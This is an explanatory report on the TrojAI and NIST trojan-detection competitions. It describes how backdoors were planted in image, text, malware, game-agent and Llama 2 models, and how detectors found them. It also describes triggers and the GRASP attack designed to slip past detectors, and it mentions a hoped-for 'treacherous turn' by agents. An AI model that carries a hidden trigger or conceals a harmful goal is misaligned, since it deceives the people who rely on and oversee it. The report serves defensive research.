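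Trigger reconstruction can also produce a working trigger for a class that nobody attacked. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows an example that Neural Cleanse produced for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The trigger looks like an airplane, and the model reasonably answers "airplane" when it is added to an image. The paper also reports that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

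### How NIST made the triggers harder

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger stays in one place, so its mask covers the same pixels in every image, as did the white squares in most of Wang's experiments. Round 1 already broke this assumption, because NIST's polygon moved with the sign. A search over fixed pixels has to find a pattern that works wherever the sign is, and that pattern need not resemble the polygon.

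In the August 2020 round, the models had 5 to 25 classes and came in more than 20 designs, up from three, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*. Some triggers were still polygons, but others were color filters of the kind found in photo apps, such as Nashville and Lomo. A filter tints the whole picture, so there is no patch to find. A mask covering a 224-by-224 image has a size of 50,176, so the size penalty pushes the search away from it. Even without the penalty, the mask and pattern can't reproduce most filters accurately, because a filter changes each pixel according to its original color, while the pattern adds the same colors to every picture.

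NIST also varied whether a trigger affected one, two or all classes. To make a trigger work on only one class, the test laboratories also put it on images of other classes and left those labels correct. The network then learned to respond to the polygon on only one kind of sign. This is model B in the table above, and it violated the assumption that a trigger works on any input. Wang and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed searching every pair of source and target classes. They got this to work on a digit classifier, but a 25-class model needs 600 searches this way, compared with 25 if triggers are assumed to be universal.

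Performers at Indiana University Bloomington worked out part of why such trojans are hard to find. They compare the probabilities of inputs and answers in the model's ordinary task with those in the same task plus the trojan, and argue that a trojan is easier to detect when the two distributions lie further apart. Under mild conditions, the distance $d$ between them satisfies

$$d \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(\mathcal{B}), \qquad Z = 1 - \Pr(A(\mathcal{B})) + \beta\Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

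where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of inputs the trigger works on, $A(\mathcal{B})$ is those inputs with the trigger added, and $\beta$ reflects how much training exaggerated the frequency of triggered inputs. Take $\beta = 1$ and a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. If it works on every input, the limit on $d$ is 0.5. If it works on one of 25 equally common classes, $\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ is 0.04 and the limit drops to about 0.04. A trigger that works only in its exact form also shrinks $\mathcal{B}$, since near copies no longer count.

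Some models had as many as four triggers, each with its own source and target class. This weakens the outlier test, which works only when most labels are untouched. In Wang's 43-class traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than eight labels had trojans, although the search still recovered the triggers. In a five-class model, two targets would be 40% of the labels, a larger share than eight of 43.

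The test laboratories later also made triggers depend on position or color. For example, a trigger might work only at the bottom left of the sign, or only if the polygon was red. A position condition defeats a detector that tries a candidate patch in only one spot. A color condition makes rough reconstructions less useful. Wang's reconstructed triggers often worked despite having the wrong colors, but a search gets no signal from trying a blue polygon on a model trained to ignore blue ones.

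### What the performers added

The Purdue-led team developed K-Arm to address the most pressing problem, the number of searches. Neural Cleanse runs a full search for each label in turn. K-Arm instead works on one label for a while and then chooses which to work on next, favoring labels whose triggers are already small or are shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a label that started badly. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger remained larger than many of the others until the fifth pass, but K-Arm still identified the target because its trigger was shrinking quickly. The team reports that K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, and was slightly more accurate.

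The same team later wrote ODSCAN for object detectors, which find several objects in one image. ODSCAN first uses a few clean images to shortlist the most likely pairs of victim and target classes, then runs the compute-heavy search only on those.

False alarms needed a different remedy. The Purdue-led team found many ordinary features that worked as triggers, especially in the August 2020 round. Its Ex-Ray method checks whether a candidate trigger does more than add the target class's usual appearance:

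1. Take clean images of the two classes, V and T, and find the smallest group of internal neurons whose values can be swapped to make the model take V for T and T for V. These neurons encode how the two classes differ.
2. Do the same with plain V images and V images carrying the candidate trigger.
3. Compare the two groups. If they overlap heavily, the trigger probably consists of T's normal features, like the airplane above, and Ex-Ray dismisses it.

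Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, of ABS by 17% to 41%, and of a scanner from SRI by 2% to 15%. NIST also trained all 1,008 of the models it published for Round 3 to resist adversarial examples, according to *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, its data record for that round. Part of any improvement between those two rounds may therefore come from models that were easier to scan rather than from better detectors.

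SRI's TopoTrigger searches for triggers that are in one piece, as a sticker would be. An unconstrained search tends to produce specks scattered over the image, so TopoTrigger penalizes disconnected pieces using persistent homology, a mathematical technique for measuring how the parts of a shape connect. It also runs the search several times, each time favoring triggers that differ in shape and color from those already found. This helps when the target label is unknown, because the first trigger found may be a pattern that happens to change the model's answer but wasn't planted. A small neural network then uses the candidates' shapes and colors, and how reliably they change the model's answer, to predict whether the model has a trojan.

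SRI's team reports that TopoTrigger did much better than other published methods on Rounds 1 and 4, and that both the connectedness penalty and the variety reward contributed. But its final step must be trained on models already labeled clean or trojaned. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models, so the method suited the early rounds, which had a thousand labeled examples, better than the later ones. Its preference for compact patches also doesn't help when the trigger is a color filter.

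To find filter triggers, the Purdue-led team searched outside pixel space. FeatureRE looks for a trigger among the network's internal features, where a change of style can be as simple as a patch is in pixels. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and an image transformation together, so the "patch" may be in the image's frequencies, for example. The team reports 93% detection accuracy for FeatureRE and says that UNICORN's rebuilt triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average. Those figures come mostly from standard academic datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not from TrojAI rounds. UNICORN's figure also doesn't measure how often the method tells a trojaned model from a clean one.

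Performers also studied why following gradients leads to a trigger. They found that a trojaned model's answer changes little when a triggered input is varied slightly, so a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. They used this finding to build an attack called GRASP, although IARPA had declined to fund new attacks. GRASP changes the model's behavior around the trigger so that gradient-based searches miss it while the trojan still works. Inversion had benefited from trojans that weren't designed to evade it.

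### Searching for words

The text rounds began in March 2021 with sentiment classification, where the model labels a review as positive or negative. Later rounds covered named-entity recognition, where the model finds the names of people, places and so on, and question answering, where it picks out the answer from a passage.

The text triggers were single words or short phrases inserted into the text. Some were odd, meaningless combinations of words, and others were common idioms. An odd combination is unlikely to appear by accident, but a reader may notice it. An idiom attracts less attention, but somebody will eventually use it innocently and set off the trojan. The test laboratories never tried a textual equivalent of the color filter, such as a trigger based on writing style, so the image triggers tested a wider range of assumptions than the text triggers did.

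Inversion is still awkward for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. A gradient may indicate that shifting a word's numerical representation slightly in some direction would move the model toward "negative", but usually no word lies at the shifted point. Trying every phrase is also impractical. BERT, the Google language model behind much text classification at the time, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words), which can form about 28 trillion three-token sequences.

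DBS, from the Purdue-led team, gets around this by searching over mixtures of tokens. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of the tokens' representations. The weights can change smoothly, so the search can use gradients again. But nobody can type a mixture of 30,522 tokens, so the search has to end with nearly all the weight on one token at each position.

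DBS controls this with a setting called temperature. Let $z_i$ be the score the search has given token $i$. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature $T$ of 10, their weights are 52% and 48%. At 1 they are 73% and 27%, and at 0.1 the first token has more than 99.99%. A search that started at a low temperature would settle on one token immediately and often get stuck on a real word that has little effect. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually. The real trigger should be an excellent solution at every temperature, so the search can rule out other candidates without losing it.

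The team tested DBS on 1,584 models from Rounds 6 to 8 and on 120 others with stealthier trojans from other research. DBS beat four other search methods, with detection accuracy up to 12.2% higher than the closest of them and up to 43.4% higher than the weakest.

PICCOLO, from the same group, uses a similar method with whole words. It replaces the step that cuts text into tokens with matrix multiplications, so that gradients can pass through it, and then searches for a probability distribution over words. The main difference is that PICCOLO takes the most likely words and reports a trojan if the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. It doesn't try to recover the full trigger, because the number of words in the trigger is unknown and a partial phrase may not set off the trojan. The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks published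 elsewhere. It reached an AUC of around 0.9, and the team credits it with first place in Rounds 6 and 7.

SRI's team studied what happens inside a trojaned BERT model when the trigger appears. BERT processes each token by drawing on the others, and numbers called attention weights determine how much each one contributes. These weights normally depend on context, but in trojaned models the trigger token captured the attention regardless of the surrounding text, an effect the researchers call attention drift. They examined it by removing individual attention heads, the units that compute these weights, and found that drift could distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. This supports PICCOLO's approach, since a model that attends to one word over all others should also be very sensitive to that word. However, the drift appears when the input contains the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have,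 so a detector based on drift still needs a way to generate likely trigger words.

An attacker can also split a trigger between an image and a sentence, so that the trojan activates only when both are present. SRI's TIJO searches for both halves together in models that answer questions about images. It looks for the visual half among the features the model extracts from the image, because gradients can't easily reach the pixels. On TrojVQA, a benchmark separate from the TrojAI rounds, TIJO raised the AUC for detecting these two-part trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

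### Scores, running times and the final verdict

NIST published AUCs as well as cross-entropies for the Round 1 holdout models. Both IceTorch submissions had an AUC of 0.97, Perspecta had 0.92, and trojaicy and Cassandra-XF had just under 0.90. The last two missed the cross-entropy pass mark of 0.3465, although they ranked the models almost as well as Perspecta did. Much of the gap between passing and failing probably came from how the teams set their probabilities.

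NIST found that a software bug had also left some models with the label "poisoned" but no trigger, including two of the 100 test models. A detector that correctly gave both a 5% chance of having a trojan would have received a penalty of 3 for each, adding 0.06 to its test score. The bug didn't affect the holdout models, which may partly explain why IceTorch and Perspecta scored better on them.

Reese and colleagues list results for three teams in the chapter on inversion. These are the entries for image classification and text, with AUC first and cross-entropy second:

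| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | | |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 / 0.33 | | 0.95 / 0.31 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 / 0.26 | | 0.79 / 0.79 |
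| Named entities, May 2021 | 0.92 / 0.30 | | 0.83 / 0.51 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 / 0.31 | | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| "NLP summary", January 2022 | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.85 / 0.48 | |
| Images, September 2022 | | 0.86 / 0.48 | |

(Indiana also entered the January 2022 round, with 0.75 and 0.59.)

Purdue's results are notably consistent, with a cross-entropy below 0.3465 in all nine rounds where it has an entry, even though NIST was changing the triggers, the tasks and the number of training models. Its AUCs are slightly higher for text than for images, despite the difficulty that words pose. The narrower range of text triggers could explain that, but the rounds differ in too many other ways to be sure. The scores probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat, because the leading submissions in some of these rounds did worse on the holdout models.

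Indiana's 6.19 in August 2020 comes with an AUC of 0.71, so its detector could somewhat separate trojaned models from clean ones, but it must have assigned extreme probabilities to some models it got wrong. The September 2022 image round is more telling. The only inversion entry has an AUC of 0.86, while a submission outside this list reached 0.966. The chapter gives no inversion result for the August 2023 question-answering round.

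Reconstructing triggers took a lot of computing. On a single graphics processor, Neural Cleanse needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label for the 1,283-label face recognizer, or 5.2 hours in total, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full search of their largest models would take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and then finishing only the promising ones. Object detectors took even more computing because the search also had to consider many boxes in each picture. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes, while ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds. Once trained, detectors that only examine a model's weights can give an answer almost immediately, which matters to a buyer with many models to check.

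If the search succeeds, the buyer can put the rebuilt trigger on new images or into new sentences and watch the model fail, which a probability alone doesn't allow. But Reese and colleagues note that inversion needs a small, consistent trigger and careful tuning, and that it can struggle when several triggers share a target or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

Their conclusion that inversion was arguably the most successful approach, "especially as model sizes grew larger during later phases", is reasonable for the 2021 text rounds, where Purdue did well on one task after another with few training models. It is weaker for images, where the last result listed for inversion was also among its least impressive. The count behind the conclusion is also generous. The chapter credits inversion with acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds and lists 17, but two of those are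 game-playing rounds in which SRI's detector measured how sensitive the model was to its inputs, a method the chapter acknowledges doesn't explicitly perform trigger inversion.

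## Malware, agent and object-detection rounds: judging a model by its weights

Trigger inversion works best when a program can adjust the input smoothly, as it can with photographs. From the summer of 2022, TrojAI added models whose inputs are harder to adjust this way, such as a list of statistics about a PDF file or a game agent's view of a grid. Several teams used weight analysis on these models, which avoids the search for a trigger. The detector usually examines the stored weights without running the network, looking for differences that planting a trojan tends to leave. Since every network has weights, the same software can in principle check both a malware filter and a game-playing agent.

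### What the new models did

An object detector draws a labeled box around each thing it finds in a picture. NIST ran two rounds on object detectors, Round 10 in the summer of 2022 and Round 13 in February 2023. A trigger could change a box's label, delete the box, move it, or add one where there was nothing. Reese and colleagues show a photograph in which the model finds every zebra except the one with a patch on it. Some triggers affected only the object they were on, while others could sit in the background and affect every object of a class. In one real-world scene, the trigger lies in a roundabout, where people might mistake it for public art.

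The malware rounds began in December 2022 with classifiers that label PDF files harmless or malicious. The classifier works from 135 numbers that describe the file, such as its page count and how many JavaScript objects it contains. The test laboratories planted the trojans without mislabeling anything:

1. They trained a clean model and used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a model's answers, to find the most influential features.
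2. They picked between 3 and 30 of these features and chose a value for each, either the most common or the least common in the data. This combination of values was the trigger.
3. They gave some harmless files the trigger values, threw out any that no longer corresponded to a valid PDF, and left the label "harmless" in place.
4. They trained a new model on the result. It learned to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless file, so an attacker could add the same combination to a malicious one.

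Later rounds used Android apps, botnet traffic and packers (tools that compress or disguise a program). In the Android round, the trigger could change only the hardware and permission entries in an app's manifest, because an attacker can edit those without breaking the app. For the botnet round, the laboratories turned the first 784 bytes of each network session into a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image and trained image classifiers on these images.

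The game agents learned by trial and error, with a reward for doing well. In LavaWorld (Round 14, July 2023), an agent starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the opposite corner. A line of lava with a single gap lies between them, and stepping into the lava kills the agent. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step $t$, out of at most $T$ steps, it earns

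$$R = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T}$$

and otherwise it earns nothing. With a limit of 100 steps, arriving at step 20 earns 0.82 and arriving at step 80 earns 0.28, so the agent learns to hurry.

To plant a trojan, the evaluators trained the agent part of the time in a second version of the world. There they multiplied every number in the agent's view by a constant and added another constant, and this distorted view was the trigger. They also reversed the reward, so that walking into lava paid and reaching the goal did not. The trained agent goes to the green square when its view is normal and into the lava when its view is distorted. (The formula printed in the final report doesn't quite do this. It replaces $R$ with $1-R$ only where $R$ is positive, which would pay the agent for reaching the goal late and never for touching lava. The accompanying text describes the reversed version, and the trojaned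 agents did walk into lava.)

An attacker would rarely be able to alter every number between a camera and a network. Randomized LavaWorld (Round 16, August 2023) therefore scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger, a pattern that can occur by chance. Once the agent saw the cross, the reward stayed reversed until the end of the game and paid only for stepping onto the cross itself. In a later round, the agent was a wheeled robot that turned toward an obstacle when other moving objects flanked or tailed it. (The evaluators also hoped to see a treacherous turn, in which an agent conceals a harmful goal until nobody can stop it, but none appeared without deliberate poisoning.)

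### Summary statistics and the order of neurons

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tests whether trojaned models have larger weights, as one might expect because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The test used models from the September 2022 image round and measured weight size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a detector based on them was right half the time, no better than chance. A random forest that received the norm of each tensor (a block of weights, such as those of one layer) separately was right 64% of the time, so the variation in weight sizes across the network provided some evidence of the trojan. By its own account, the paper has no strong explanation for why these features should work.

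The team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used many more statistics. For each layer, and sometimes for each channel within a layer, its software calculates figures such as the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and skewness of the weights. It can also reshape a layer into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. A standard classifier, trained on models that NIST had labeled clean or trojaned, then uses these figures to estimate the probability that a model is trojaned.

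Statistics like these also avoid the problem that the neurons within a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections moves many of the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes, so an attacker could shuffle a whole network without affecting the trojan. Shuffling doesn't change the largest weight in a layer or the mean.

SRI's team wanted a detector that would learn its own statistics but ignore the order of the weights. In general, a polynomial in three weights with terms up to the second degree has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single weights and nine for the products of pairs. If reordering the weights must not change the result, the three single-weight coefficients have to be equal, and the nine pair coefficients reduce to two, one for squares and one for products of different weights. That leaves four coefficients, which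 would be enough even for a million weights.

The method needed too much memory for large networks. Ten layers with a million weights each didn't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor, so SRI tried it only on the small PDF classifiers. On those, it reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SRI's hand-designed histograms. ICSI's simpler figures reached 0.99 in the same round.

These are ICSI's results for seven consecutive rounds. The last column divides the total running time by the number of test models:

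| Round | Models | AUC | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware classifiers | 0.99 | 5 |
| 13 | Object detectors | 0.75 | 668 |
| 14 | LavaWorld agents | 0.99 | 3 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 12 |
| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld agents | 0.95 | 3 |
| 17 | Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | 6 |
| 18 | Botnet traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 11 |

Most of the running times are much shorter than those of trigger inversion, but the speed of weight analysis depends on which features a team calculates. The exception is Round 13, where ICSI extracted a large number of features from the object detectors and computed eigenvalues for many of their tensors. This took about 11 minutes per model, longer than the trigger-inversion method ODSCAN had needed in Round 10.

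### Adding up the last layer

The team at the University of California San Diego needed only one layer and some addition. In most image classifiers, the last layer gives each class $k$ a score

$$s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,h_j + b_k$$

where $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, $W_{kj}$ is how much that feature counts toward class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. In common designs the feature strengths are never negative, so a positive weight can only help a class.

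Suppose a trojan makes the model label anything with a sticker on it "speed limit", including stop signs and yield signs. The speed-limit class then has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other classes, and it tends to build up positive weights in training. Adding up each class's row of weights should therefore give one unusually large sum.

To decide whether a sum is unusual, the team uses Dixon's Q test, a method for finding a single outlier in a small sample. Q is the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbor, divided by the range of all the values. Take a model with five classes whose row sums are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0:

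$$Q = \frac{4.0 - 2.3}{4.0 - 2.0} = \frac{1.7}{2.0} = 0.85$$

Standard tables give a critical value of about 0.71 for five values at the 5% level. Since 0.85 is higher, the test flags the fifth class as a likely trojan target.

Q can be low for a trojaned model that has more than one target class. If the sums are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.9 and 4.0, two classes stand out, but the gap at the top is only 0.1, so Q drops to 0.05. This could happen in TrojAI, where models could have up to four triggers. Q is also designed for triggers that work on every class, but many of the program's triggers worked on only one. With only two classes, as in the PDF round, the gap always equals the range, so Q is 1 for clean and trojaned models alike.

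The basic test requires no labeled models, and a buyer could run it quickly on a single suspicious image classifier. The San Diego team suggests using a large labeled collection such as TrojAI's to set a better threshold, because the natural variation in row sums differs between network designs. The final report's description of the test includes no contest scores.

### Logistic regression on the raw weights

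The linear classifier drops the summaries and uses individual weights. Its developers, most of them at the contractor Peraton, asked whether clean and trojaned models are linearly separable. If each model is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, can a flat boundary put the clean models on one side and the trojaned ones on the other? They used logistic regression, which gives a model with weights $x$ the probability

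$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

of having a trojan. The coefficients $w$ set how much each weight in the model counts, and $b$ shifts the whole result up or down.

A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, while a contestant has perhaps a hundred labeled networks. With so many more weights than examples, some combination will separate the examples by luck. Most of the method is therefore preparation:

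1. Group the labeled models by architecture and train a separate classifier for each group, since a given weight has to play the same part in every model.
2. If all the models in a group started from the same pre-trained network, subtract that network's weights. Then divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. Test each tensor separately and keep the 25 that best distinguish clean from trojaned models on examples held back for checking. Without this step, a table of word representations with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with 64.
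4. Calculate an AUC for every single weight in those tensors and keep the 1,000 furthest from 0.5. An AUC near zero is as useful as one near 1, because it belongs to a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned models.
5. Fit the logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

The subtraction in step 2 matters because fine-tuning usually changes a network very little. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the pre-trained network, 0.501 in a clean model and 0.506 in a trojaned one. The two final values differ by about 1%, but the trojaned model's change is six times as large. For a linear classifier, subtraction helps only in combination with the division, which then compares each change with the others in the same tensor. Subtraction alone would make no difference to such a classifier because it moves every model by the same amount.

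The paper compares the method's standard version with the best competing entry on NIST's leaderboard. Both figures are AUCs:

| Round | Task | Labeled models | Architectures | Linear classifier | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | LavaWorld | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
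| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Peraton's team ran the same method on all six rounds, while its rivals had generally tailored their software to each one. The method won one round and tied in two, which is impressive for a technique taught early in statistics courses. However, ICSI's summary statistics did better in two of the four rounds that both teams report, with 0.75 in Round 13 and 0.95 in Round 16.

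### What reached 0.93 in Round 13

In Round 13, the training models differed from the test models in both distribution and triggers. The linear classifier had learned which weights indicated a trojan in the training models, but this was almost no help in detecting trojans in the test models.

The paper on the linear classifier says only that the winner used "a form of trigger inversion". Based on the figures in the final report, that method was ODSCAN, which had an AUC of 0.926. ODSCAN searches for a trigger in each model it examines, so it relies much less on the test models resembling the training models.

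ODSCAN also suited the round because it searches only for polygons, the shape of NIST's triggers. It lets the polygons change shape during the search, since a rough reconstruction may not set off some object detectors, which respond only to a trigger with the right pattern. Even so, many of its reconstructed triggers worked on only 50% to 70% of images, and accidental patches in clean models can work on more than half. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the model is about the boxes it mislabels. In its developers' tests on 594 models from the two object-detection rounds, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

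SRI's best approach in Round 13 also worked without the weights, by counting how often a model mistook one class for another on images with candidate triggers. It reached an AUC of 0.76. Analyzing how those images would push the weights up or down reached only 0.51, though the same analysis had reached 0.90 or more in two other rounds.

### Random starts, fine-tuned models and sorting

Fine-tuning a network tends to leave each neuron with roughly the same function, so weight number 5,000 in one model is comparable with weight number 5,000 in another model fine-tuned from the same network. In two networks trained from different random weights, the neuron that responds to red borders might be the 12th in one and the 431st in the other, so comparing weights by position makes little sense.

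The linear classifier uses the weights in each tensor sorted from smallest to largest, so (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). It then compares the smallest weight with the smallest, the median with the median, and so on. Sorting removes the effect of shuffling the neurons but also discards any information about where a weight was. Several ways of lining the neurons up were also tested, but none reliably beat sorting.

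For randomly initialized models, the developers used those from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They compared them with the fine-tuned models of TrojAI's Round 11:

| Starting point | Network and task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.0 |
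| Random | ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | MobileNet, Round 11 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet, Round 11 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer, Round 11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on three of the four randomly initialized sets, but its effect on fine-tuned models is less clear. The ResNet result fell from 1.0 to 0.80 with sorting, yet the same sorted version scored 0.99 on the Round 11 leaderboard, level with the unsorted one. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On the leaderboard, sorting made no difference in Round 10 and lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 in Round 15.

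The LavaWorld agents don't fit the pattern either. They also started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 on them and sorting gave no improvement. An unsorted comparison can therefore work on randomly initialized models, at least when the networks are small and the task is always the same. One possible reason is that some weights keep their place even in a randomly initialized network. For example, each constant in the last layer belongs to the same action, such as turning left, in every agent.

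### Why larger models hide trojans better

ICSI kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, increased the size of the trojaned networks, and found that weight analysis became less accurate. Its explanation is that a small network uses most of its capacity for its main task, so training has to change some weights a lot to add a trojan, and those changes stand out. A large network doing an easy task has spare capacity, so training can add the same trojan through many slight changes, each of which looks like normal variation.

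The linear classifier's results in Round 9, a text round from January 2022, fit the same pattern. On question answering, the round's hardest task, it did better on the simpler networks Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa. The classifier's developers propose avoiding networks much larger than a task requires, so that any tampering is more visible, but they had not tested this defense.

Neither result shows that size itself is the cause. A larger network also gives the detector more features to choose from, so the detector needs more labeled examples to avoid overfitting. ICSI warns that trojans may also be easier to detect depending on the architecture, with clearer signs in ResNet networks than in VGG networks, an older design. A buyer with one large model and few examples would face the same difficulty either way. Choosing a smaller model also has limited benefit, because many vendors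 now start from a large general-purpose network whatever the task.

### A buyer without a hundred examples

Contestants using weight analysis had far more information than the buyer IARPA had in mind would have. In each of the six rounds above, they had between 120 and 288 labeled models, and in most rounds NIST had made the test models by the same process. A classifier trained in these conditions may have learned to recognize patterns in how the test laboratories made their models, as well as signs of a trojan.

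Several results support this suspicion. The linear classifier generally needed about 50 labeled models, and its developers limited their leaderboard comparison to rounds with at least 40 per architecture. In Round 9, the 210 labeled models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, leaving about 23 for each classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. Even after the developers added the test models to the training data, the average AUC on the holdout models was only 0.77. When NIST changed the process between training and test in Round 13, the method failed completely.

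The Purdue-led team made a related complaint, saying that Round 10 favored detectors trained on other models because it used only two architectures and one dataset. The team had a competing method to defend. Its customized version of ODSCAN scored 0.96 in that round, the highest among the rivals and the same as the linear classifier, so the advantage can't have been overwhelming.

Fine-tuning from a common source also helped weight analysis, because detectors could subtract the pre-trained network's weights from each model's. This is fairly close to comparing a model with a known untampered copy, which IARPA had ruled out. Without the subtraction, the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in Round 10, from 0.99 to 0.97 in Round 11 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in Round 15. These losses are modest, but even without the subtraction the models shared an ancestor and their neurons were aligned.

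An attacker could break that alignment by shuffling the neurons before delivering the model, but this probably wouldn't defeat the method. A version that sorted the weights and used no reference network scored 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91 in the same three rounds. Having similar labeled examples therefore seems to have mattered more than having access to the original network.

A determined buyer could train the example models itself. NIST needed five to ten hours to train a simple image classifier, so training 50 would take between 10 and 21 days on one machine. An intelligence agency could spend that long on an important model. It would have to know the model's architecture, find similar training data and guess what sort of trigger the attacker had used.

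The last guess may not need to be exact. The linear classifier's developers trained 400 small networks to recognize pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. With sorting, a detector trained on one kind of trigger had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other. But this experiment changed only the trigger, and a buyer's guesses about the data and the training procedure would also be off.

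The best argument for weight analysis is that it is fast enough for a buyer to use before trying slower methods. According to *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), detectors in the first four contest rounds had only one or two days for the entire test set, or roughly 10 to 14 minutes per model. The Peraton and Indiana University team suggests screening models by their weights and then checking the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

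If an organization has 1,000 models to check and inversion takes five minutes for each, checking them all takes 83 hours. A weight detector that needs five seconds per model can screen them in under an hour and a half, and if it flags 100, running inversion on those takes just over eight more hours. But inversion can't catch a trojaned model that the screen has already passed, so the screen has to flag models even on weak evidence. Routine compression may cause more errors, because pruning a network or storing its weights less precisely can hide or imitate the traces of a trojan.

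NIST made later rounds harder by releasing fewer training models. The botnet round of February 2024 had 48, and ICSI's AUC fell to 0.72. Its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5. The small training set may not explain this result, because SRI's entry in the final report's list of inversion results scored only 0.71 in the same round, and the networks were much larger than those in the PDF round. In March NIST issued a second version with 384 training models and randomized the network addresses so that the classifiers couldn't rely on them.

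The program also tried to keep the problem hard by preferring to train models from random weights. Reese and colleagues write that fine-tuning from a single source made detection "significantly easier", and that the laboratories trained from scratch whenever they could, but often they couldn't. Four of the six rounds in the linear classifier's table used fine-tuned models, including Round 13, where the classifier performed poorly even though the models had a common source.

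Fine-tuning is also a realistic method of attack, and Liu, Ma and colleagues had already used it on published models in 2017. A buyer who recognizes the original model can download it and subtract its weights from those of the suspect model, which is a sensible precaution outside the contest too. The large-language-model rounds all used fine-tuned models because even the smaller ones needed too much computing to train from scratch.

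## Large language models and the rounds on removing trojans

NIST released its first round of large language models in April 2024. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the test set consisted of 12 copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which NIST had trained further to predict the next token in English text. Six of the 12 had trojans. NIST retrained all the weights in six models. In the others it used LoRA, a method that takes less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

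Contestants received two training models, both trojaned, and had to get clean ones from a public repository. This left too few labeled examples for the weight classifiers used in earlier rounds, which needed about 50. Submissions had 30 minutes of computing time per model.

The trojans followed a call-and-response pattern. When a certain word or phrase appeared in the text, the model produced words the attacker had chosen.

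### Phrases the models had memorized

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output, and it learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. NIST's training text contained the trigger many times, so the trojaned models learned to write the trigger as well as to respond to it. This doesn't happen with an image classifier, because it outputs only a label.

Reese and colleagues give the example of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the evaluators asked a trojaned model to continue a text from the word "mercury", it always wrote "laboratory thermometer". A clean model might continue with the planet, the metal or the singer. The models also often completed the attacker's response once they had its first token.

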